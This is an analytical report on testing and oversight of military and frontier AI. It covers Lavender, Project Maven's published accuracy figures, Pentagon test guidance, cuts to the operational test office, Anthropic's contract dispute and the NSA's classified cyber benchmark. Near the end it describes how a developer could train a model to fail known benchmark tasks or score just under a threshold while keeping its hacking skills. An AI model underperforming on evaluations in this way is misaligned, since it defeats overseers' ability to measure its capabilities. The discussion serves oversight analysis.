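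B. defended the system, saying he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". His argument is serious, because grieving and exhausted analysts also make mistakes, and nobody has published their error rate. The army could have had analysts investigate a few hundred people without seeing Lavender's scores, then had a separate group check both sets of decisions against a strict definition of a fighter. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether Lavender's 10 percent error rate was better or worse than that of the people who did the work before.

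MacKenzie's certainty trough fits these witnesses fairly well. B., who used the output, said it had "proven itself", while the source closest to the training data had doubts about what went into it. B. also said that he had "zero added value as a human" and only stamped the machine's choices.

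## Project Maven and testing at the Pentagon

The American military demonstrates its targeting system, Maven, in public, whereas the Israeli army has denied most of what its officers said about Lavender. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times as many as they could have struck without it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Pentagon also has a written method for testing AI and an office, created by Congress, that independently checks whether weapons work. But in 2025 the defense secretary cut that office's staff by more than half, and in 2026 he told commanders that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

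### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because it feared falling behind in a possible conflict with China, according to a Carnegie Endowment interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project. Maven's first job was to find people and vehicles in drone video. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more than analysts could watch, and some footage was never watched.

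Special operations troops who were early users of the software found it useless and disconnected it, according to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare. A Maven contractor then worked with them until they found that the software sometimes helped. During one live raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

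Most users now know Maven through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. An image model draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike, and watches the result. Troops used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. People are still responsible for checking the model's labels.

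Large language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks. Analysts can use a language model to question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget. He put it fully under the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. By September all the combatant commands were using it, and the office was adding data on logistics, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

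### How often Maven is right

Most published evidence for Maven concerns its speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the published comparison doesn't show how many targets the staff identified correctly.

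The public accuracy figures are old and secondhand. One is in the Lawfare review and another in *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a short article on an AI education site. The other two deserve less trust because they appear in The world this wiki's *Maven Smart System*, a language model's digest of the Economist's reporting.

| When and where | Published figure |
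|---|---|
| First field trials, about 2017 | More than half of detections were wrong |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines (no dates given) | Success rate fell from 70% to 30% |
| Tests reported by 2024 | Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time; analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps, 84% |
| Ukraine, after 2022 | About ten wrong detections per square kilometer |

These figures measure different things. The first measures precision, but the accounts don't make clear whether "success rate" means the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its labels that were right. The analysts' 84 percent shows that people also make many mistakes.

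The fall from 70 to 30 percent, if accurate, is probably the most useful figure because it has a clear cause. People appeared against dust in Afghanistan and against jungle in the Philippines. The article on the AI education site also reports that Maven's training data emphasized deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. Good results in one war may therefore not predict how well a system will perform in the next.

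How bad the Ukrainian figure is depends on how people use the detections. Suppose Maven scans 1,000 square kilometers containing 500 military vehicles and finds 60 percent of them. It will produce 300 correct detections and about 10,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 3 percent. An analyst who needs five seconds to judge each detection would take about 14 hours to check them all. That may be much faster than searching the area by eye, but a commander who fired at the detections without checking them would almost always hit the wrong thing.

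Image models have improved since then, and Maven's current error rates may be much lower, but no official accuracy figure from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The older figures also cover only object detection, not how often a language model misreads a document or proposes a bad course of action.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer because staff can work in parallel and had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Checking each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon could easily have found them, but the public accounts don't show how long the checks took.

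According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), Maven's recommendations contributed to a mistaken attack on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 civilians. This is weak evidence about the cause, because AI software wrote the summary and the OECD does not present it as an official view. An investigator would need to know whether an image model mislabeled the building, an old database entry listed it as military, or a person chose it for some other reason. Better tests of the image model would help only in the first case.

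### How the Pentagon means to test AI

A committee of outside experts, working at the Air Force's request, found that the service was poorly prepared to test AI (National Academies, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Its testing of AI relied on "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures. The Air Force had no service-wide group of AI experts, no general policy for testing AI, and no standard way to measure how well people and AI worked together. Its chief of AI testing lacked the authority to change this. The committee wanted a general or a senior civilian to have that authority and report to the secretary of the Air Force.

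The committee found that most of the projects it reviewed had followed sound commercial practice, and it used Maven to illustrate why rigorous testing matters and why developers must retrain models when conditions change. It also found that testers may not know which requirements to test a system against if its behavior keeps changing as it takes in new data, a problem that more money and staff won't easily solve.

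Two years later the department published its first guide to testing these systems during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Its guidance to government test teams is non-binding. It starts from the premise that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, a model may have billions of parameters with no obvious meaning, and developers revise models quickly. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that passed one set of tests will pass a slightly different one.

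Take a model for spotting military trucks in drone video. Under the guidebook's approach, testing it would go roughly like this:

1. Testers join while the model is still a prototype, because developers will keep changing it and somebody has to evaluate the changes.
2. They help to write requirements that they can test. "Finds trucks reliably" is too vague. "Finds 90 percent of trucks in forest, with no more than one false detection per square kilometer" is better, provided they can get enough video of forests.
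3. They test the data. If nearly all the training video shows deserts, or the people labeling it confused army trucks with farm trucks, the model will probably repeat the problem.
4. They test the model and count its hits, misses and false alarms in a table like the one for the shipping containers. They can supplement these trials with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property.
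5. They test the whole system with its users. The guidebook stresses "calibrated trust", which means that people rely on a system about as much as it deserves. Testers could plant wrong labels and count how many the analysts accept. The results should influence the plan for using the system, since a model may be good enough to suggest where to look but not what to hit.
6. They continue testing after troops receive the system, because the model, the enemy and the landscape will all change.

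Lavender's 20-second reviews would probably have failed the fifth step, however accurate the software was in a laboratory.

The guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. Palantir had announced Claude's move to classified networks three months before the guidebook came out, so the advice suited Maven's image models better than Claude, its newest part. The guidebook also couldn't fix the lack of experts and of an official with authority that the National Academies had found.

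### Cuts to the operational test office

Three months after the guidebook appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress had created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air defense gun failed its tests. DOT&E approves the armed services' plans for operational tests, confirms that the tests took place and evaluates the results, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO). The law requires DOT&E to oversee the most expensive programs, and it chooses which others to oversee. Its findings go straight to the defense secretary and Congress, so a program manager can't easily suppress them.

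Hegseth's order (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It allowed only one senior executive and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and "non-essential" work that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

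Sources disagree about how many people worked there before. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. In 2025 the total given was 94 staff, including military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from what is now called the Government Accountability Office, breaks down the civilian posts by unit:

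| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 total is 37 lower than 126, possibly because the table leaves out units that no longer exist. One of these was the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which Hegseth's reorganization abolished. Its acting head had been a sponsor of *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), a research project on how to test AI. By January 2026 the office had regained 10 of the 16 posts it had lost in cyber and space, but only one of the 15 it had lost in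 land warfare.

The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing, ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programs, including some in fields they didn't know well. They lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped the contract of the nonprofit that stored it. They also lost secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified work. This loss may matter more than its small place in the report suggests, because outsiders can't check classified programs themselves.

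Critics objected as soon as Hegseth announced the cuts. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called them "reckless and damaging". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove an independent check. Other former officials, quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), were less worried. They thought the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not, since the services would still run their own tests.

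Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO did not identify any faulty system that reached troops because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because GAO was warning about "undocumented shortfalls", and an office with fewer testers will document fewer shortfalls. A year is also a short time for a fault to show up in combat.

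DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, includes ten department-wide programs, from the F-35 fighter to a medical records system, but not Maven. Maven was not yet a program of record, which may explain the omission. But it already had more than 20,000 users, so a system can apparently become central to American targeting before it has a public operational test report.

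On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of these annual reports from its website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable in principle, because AI makes it much easier to piece together scattered facts, but the reports were unclassified and had already been public for years. POGO found in August that many were still on the website for anyone who knew the address, and it published copies. A foreign intelligence service could easily find them, so removing the links mainly inconveniences ordinary readers.

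Removing the reports may also be illegal. One law requires an unclassified version of the annual report, and another requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

### The January 2026 AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent commanders a six-page AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) published. He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, but Hegseth didn't define the word and may have meant something looser.

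He also ordered the department to eliminate "blockers", a word followed by a list that includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. He could have meant obstacles to testing or testing itself. A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, takes the second view and argues that the strategy turns oversight into a "negotiable exception". The end of Hegseth's sentence supports that reading, because it refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

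The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can't cancel DOT&E's legal duty to oversee the largest programs, but it could presumably waive department policies, including the testing requirements in the directive on autonomous weapons.

Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. That leaves little time for the guidebook's steps, especially the test with users. Thirty days might be enough if testers already had secret test sets and trained analysts ready, then ran each new model through the same trials.

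The Chief Digital and AI Office must report monthly on how quickly its main projects deploy AI. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. A good measure of mission effect would include mistakes, but usage and speed are much easier to count. The office now runs Maven too, so it can't evaluate Maven independently.

Under the strategy, the office may order any part of the department to release data to cleared people with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses its requests must justify the refusal within seven days. If the office used this power for evaluators, they might get the realistic data that compartments often keep from them.

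### The argument for speed

Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops fight with whatever they have, and being used to an old system doesn't make it safe. Maven's first director said in 2026 that before the project, staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Tired people working that way also struck the wrong buildings. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, told a conference that the way the department had always worked was "the most risky course of action".

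Slow approval causes another problem with AI. Stanley said it could take 18 months to go from a public call for proposals to permission to run software on the department's networks. By then the vendor would have replaced the model several times, so troops would receive a worse product than the public. The test results would also apply to a version nobody else uses. A rival that accepted more risk would have had 18 months of practice using AI.

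Maven's history supports this argument. If the Pentagon had demanded high accuracy before sending it to the field, the first version would have stayed in a laboratory. Maven improved partly because troops tried it, complained and worked with a contractor to make it useful.

A simple calculation shows when speed is worth the risk. Suppose a new system is ready and a proper test would take a month. Let q be the chance that it has a serious flaw, b the number of deaths a sound system would prevent in that month, and h the number of extra deaths a flawed one would cause. Fielding it immediately is better if

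(1 − q)b > qh.

With q = 0.1 and b = 10, waiting is the better choice only if a flawed system would cause more than 90 extra deaths in the month. So someone who thinks flaws are rare and delay is deadly can reasonably oppose a test, even while admitting that the system might fail.

But nobody knows q or h without some testing. The calculation also assumes that users will notice a flaw within the month. This is likely for logistics software, because a unit that gets the wrong spare parts will complain. But a crew that destroys a farm truck from far away may never learn that it wasn't a missile launcher. The troops who first tried Maven could see that it was wrong and disconnect it, which is much harder for staff working through a thousand targets a day.

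Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest for tools whose mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, and weakest for targeting. It is also a better argument against late testing than against testing in general. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended involving testers in planning from the start and testing in repeated short rounds, which could save time as well as catch faults. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to Warren and Norcross.

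### Anthropic's objection

A supplier can also object to how the Pentagon uses a system. Anthropic was the first maker of frontier models to put them on classified networks, and its model Claude powered the language features in Maven. The company's terms, which the Pentagon had accepted, barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hegseth's strategy required all AI contracts to include the wording "any lawful use". In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits and accept that wording, but Anthropic refused.

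The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company able to veto particular missions has power without public accountability. Commanders also can't rely on software whose maker might object during a war. Anthropic argues that the law may permit a use for which nobody has shown the model to be reliable. The department's testing rules for autonomous weapons offer some protection, but the department can change them.

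The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required every Pentagon contractor to remove Claude from products used in its Pentagon work. Buying from another company instead would have been an ordinary business decision. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

The Pentagon had issued the designation under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September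 ruling still stood in mid-November.

Other suppliers have probably noticed the penalty. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. An engineer at one of these companies who finds that its model is unreliable for some military task may now worry that a warning will look like a refusal. Whistleblower law gives some protection against reprisal to an employee who reports a danger to an inspector general, but it doesn't cover a company that insists on limits in a contract, so Anthropic had to rely on the courts and publicity.

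The Pentagon moved quickly from Claude to other models. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work by September 10 and had finished moving Maven months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said the department had been wrong to depend on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. Having several models could also improve testing, because evaluators could give them all the same task and investigate where their answers differed.

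Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Users' opinions are useful, but people often prefer a fluent or fast answer to a correct one. Replacing the language model in a targeting system is a large enough change that the department needs to retest both the model and its users. It may have done this in secret, but Michael didn't mention any error rates.

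## The NSA's classified benchmark for frontier models

The Pentagon tests AI models that it plans to use itself. Since the summer of 2026, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has also judged models that companies plan to sell to everyone else. A wrong result could let a powerful hacking tool reach criminals or keep a useful product off the market. President Trump gave the NSA this job on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

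### How the order works

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can find flaws in software very quickly. This helps engineers who want to fix the flaws and criminals who want to exploit them. Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, share the lead.
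2. They choose a threshold. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model.
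5. The developer and the government together pick trusted partners, who get the model next so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a company nearly finishes a model in March and asks the NSA to test it. The model solves enough of the secret hacking tasks to cross the threshold, so the director designates it. Government staff try it in April. In May the company gives it to some banks and electric utilities, which use it to look for security flaws in their own systems. The company decides when to release it to the public, because the order sets no date for that.

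The order's wording leaves unclear how much the NSA director decides. The agencies must "determine the threshold", and the director makes "such a determination". This could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The order also doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out. Developers see the government's assessments only "as appropriate". There is no appeal procedure, and the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

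### How voluntary is the program?

The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory license for new models. Critics doubt this means much. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, wrote that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all", because the NSA assigns the label using a benchmark that developers can't see or contest. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted him and agreed that developers can't opt out of the labeling.

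The NSA can test a model already on sale, as any other customer could, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The order also attaches no duty or penalty to the designation, so a developer could in principle accept it, decline to share the model and release the model the next day.

The government has other ways to apply pressure. On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions.

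The dispute was ostensibly about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post, argues that the government really wanted to force Anthropic into the testing program, because the company had released Fable 5 a week after the order without briefing officials first. The post gives no evidence of that motive, but other developers could reasonably have concluded that releasing a model without briefing officials was risky. Forlini (2026) reported that by August the government had worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6, and that Google had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the program voluntary "in name only".

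The best evidence for that view is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which Axios published on December 6. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He called the government's approach smart and proactive.

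VandeHei did not name the models, the reasons or his sources. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could be two of the "several". A rejection is harder to explain, because the order gives nobody the power to reject a model. Perhaps officials threatened to use export controls, or perhaps a company heard their concerns and decided on its own to wait. The models may well have been dangerous, but a developer that wants to avoid a rejection can't tell from VandeHei's report whether these models scored too high on the benchmark, had weak safeguards or came from a company that had annoyed the White House.

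### A framework for participants only

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and reviewed it with companies three days later. It planned to share the details only with participating companies and not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The same day, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators said they wanted to know how officials judged a model's risk, according to Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

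Some critics shared the administration's dislike of regulation. Neil Chilson, who works with Koopman at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark. But he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The same article gives two defenses of the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The second is weak because agencies often publish rules that they later revise. In a September 9 letter published by the AI policy group ARI (2026), a coalition thanked Trump for his work on AI and asked him to release the framework.

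In August the White House told developers that the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice "by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is odd for a security program because testing before release matters more for open-weight models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering adding open-weight models to the program.

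"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience on August 27. He didn't identify the companies involved or disclose whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" could mean using a model on a company's servers, running it inside a government facility or using it to test the security of classified networks. The NSA would have much more control over a test in its own facility than over one on a company's servers.

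### The lawsuit over the records

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury for the framework. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It sued all four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It did not sue the NSA, which could have relied on the 1959 law used to withhold much of the Trailblazer audit.

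The first records arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of some of the 132 pages, which were almost entirely blank. They showed that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions, but little else. In September the two sides agreed on what the government would look for next, but on October 30 it declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

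The refusal turned out to be more informative than the release. In such cases, the government has to give the other side an index that describes each document it is withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small news site, summarizes the index:

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
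| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The messages show that officials were clearing partners for early access to a covered model by June 25, about five weeks before the date on the framework. They had therefore begun treating at least one model as covered before they finished the rules. The timing fits GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on July 9, but the index names no model. The index also indicates that the government drew the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This suggests that a developer's existing customers have an advantage over a hospital or utility that has never bought from it.

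The government's legal argument for keeping the framework secret is hard to assess. The government warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security", which falls between the official wording for Secret and that for Top Secret. The seven pages could contain the threshold or describe the tests, or they could consist mostly of deadlines and confidentiality terms, in which case releasing a redacted copy would do little harm. The government claimed it couldn't separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

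### What Mythos did to the classified systems

The most famous result of an intelligence agency's test of a commercial model became public by accident. *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the committee held a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream" on June 11. At the hearing, Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. The Banking Committee never published a test report, but its *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) links to a recording of the hearing.

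Social media posts soon falsely claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Twelve days after the hearing, an unnamed official gave the AP a milder account, saying that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official cautioned that this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

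Finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, because an attacker may not be able to reach the weakness. A tester would also want to know how many systems Mythos attacked, what access it had at the start, whether people guided it, and whether anyone was defending the systems. If the agencies gave it the source code and a user account, its success would reveal little about what an outsider with neither could do. Virtual Uncle's post assumes that the NSA used copies of its networks, while The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes agencies running Mythos against their own classified environments. Neither explains how its writer knew this.

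"Hours, not weeks" also needs to be compared with how long a skilled human red team usually takes to find the same kind of flaws in the same systems. The result is alarming if the team needs three weeks, but not if it finds them in a day and most of the weeks go to writing reports.

Still, two accounts agree that intelligence agencies ran the test and that the model found real flaws quickly, and Warner had little reason to invent the conversation. The result was also plausible, because Mythos had already found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The remark therefore gave network defenders one more reason to hurry. But it isn't enough to estimate how many classified systems a foreign government could enter with such a model, or to judge whether Mythos was more dangerous than its rivals.

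The two accounts differ as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. The senator, who had heard the result in conversation, made the stronger claim, while the official, who seems to have known more about the test, added the caveat. Without the test report, nobody can tell whether Rudd explained all the caveats and Warner left them out, or whether Rudd used Warner's exact words himself.

Warner wanted the remark to support a law. He argued that the country was lucky the company had been Anthropic, and that the country couldn't rely on voluntary testing if a less scrupulous company built the next such model. His argument doesn't depend on whether Mythos broke into nine out of ten systems or only found flaws in some of them. In October another Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and a Republican, Mike Rounds, also called for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators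 press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

### The request to pause cryptography research

The government also tried to slow research that companies had not yet put into a product. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, VandeHei reported. They had not broken it. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It isn't clear whether all three did. According to a summary by Digg (2026), *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

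On December 5 the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks, but they announced no pause. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and Trump's pick to lead a new task force on superintelligence, praised the cooperation.

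This is a much better example of disclosure than Warner's remark. The companies withheld the method, which attackers could have used, and published a conclusion that others could act on by moving to the newer standards. The NSA had already issued a public warning and detailed guidance, sooner than the companies expected. Readers also had some reason to believe the result because two competing companies had reached it separately.

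The NSA's motives are harder to judge because its two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones, conflict. A weakness that nobody else knows about is useful for breaking into foreign communications, so a request to stop research and confine it to a small team could serve either purpose. The public warning is fairly good evidence that defense came first, since foreign governments can also read it and upgrade their encryption.

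Mathematicians find errors by reading each other's work, and a team of ten will miss more of them than a whole field would. A missed error could lead to a false alarm about encryption, which could make thousands of organizations replace working systems at great expense. That risk seems smaller here than usual, because experts already wanted organizations to move to the newer standards.

### The case for a secret benchmark

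The simplest reason to hide the test questions is that some might help attackers. A realistic hacking test could include a flaw that the NSA has found in real software and the developer hasn't fixed. Even without such flaws, the choice of tasks could reveal which attacks the agency worries about and which it knows how to detect.

Secrecy also makes cheating harder. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but here a developer may want a low one to avoid a month's delay. If it knew the tasks, it could train a model to fail them and leave its other hacking skills intact. If the tasks are secret, it has to make the model worse at hacking in general, which is roughly what the government wants. The threshold is worth keeping secret too, because a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it.

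This protection depends on where the NSA runs the test. If it sends the tasks to a model on the company's servers, the company could record them, and it has the most reason to cheat. To prevent this, the agency would need to run the model in its own facility or write new tasks for each test.

The third argument is the NSA's expertise. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models properly, and some of its knowledge of hacking is classified. A public benchmark would have to leave that knowledge out, so it might underestimate a model's capabilities.

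None of these arguments covers everything that the government has kept secret:

| Part of the program | Main reason to hide it | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train on them | Check that the tasks are realistic |
| Threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Check that the NSA treats companies alike |
| Trusted partners | Hackers who want a model could target them | Check for favoritism |
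| Rules and deadlines | Little apparent reason | Plan a release, propose improvements or write a better law |

The NSA could publish still more without revealing a single task. It could disclose how many tasks there are, whether it tests models with their safeguards on or off, how often it repeats a test and how many models have crossed the threshold. The first of these matters because a score on a small benchmark depends partly on luck. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and a model would solve 55 percent of all possible tasks of this kind. On a benchmark of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

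√(0.55 × 0.45 / n).

With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the model would reach the threshold more than a quarter of the time. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points, and the model would reach the threshold slightly more than 1 percent of the time. A developer that knew its model's score and the number of tasks could reasonably ask for a second test, but one told only that its model was "covered" could not.

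The testers can also make mistakes that adding more tasks wouldn't fix. A model's score depends on the tools it has, how long it may work and how well the testers write its instructions. Its developer usually knows best how to get good results from it. If the NSA sets the model up badly, the benchmark will miss a dangerous capability, and the developer can't point out the error without seeing how the test went.

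### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified benchmark but objects that, on its reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with "no outside validation". That leaves nobody with the necessary expertise in a position to catch an error. The NSA's leaders were also confident in Trailblazer, so confidence inside the agency is a poor substitute for a second test.

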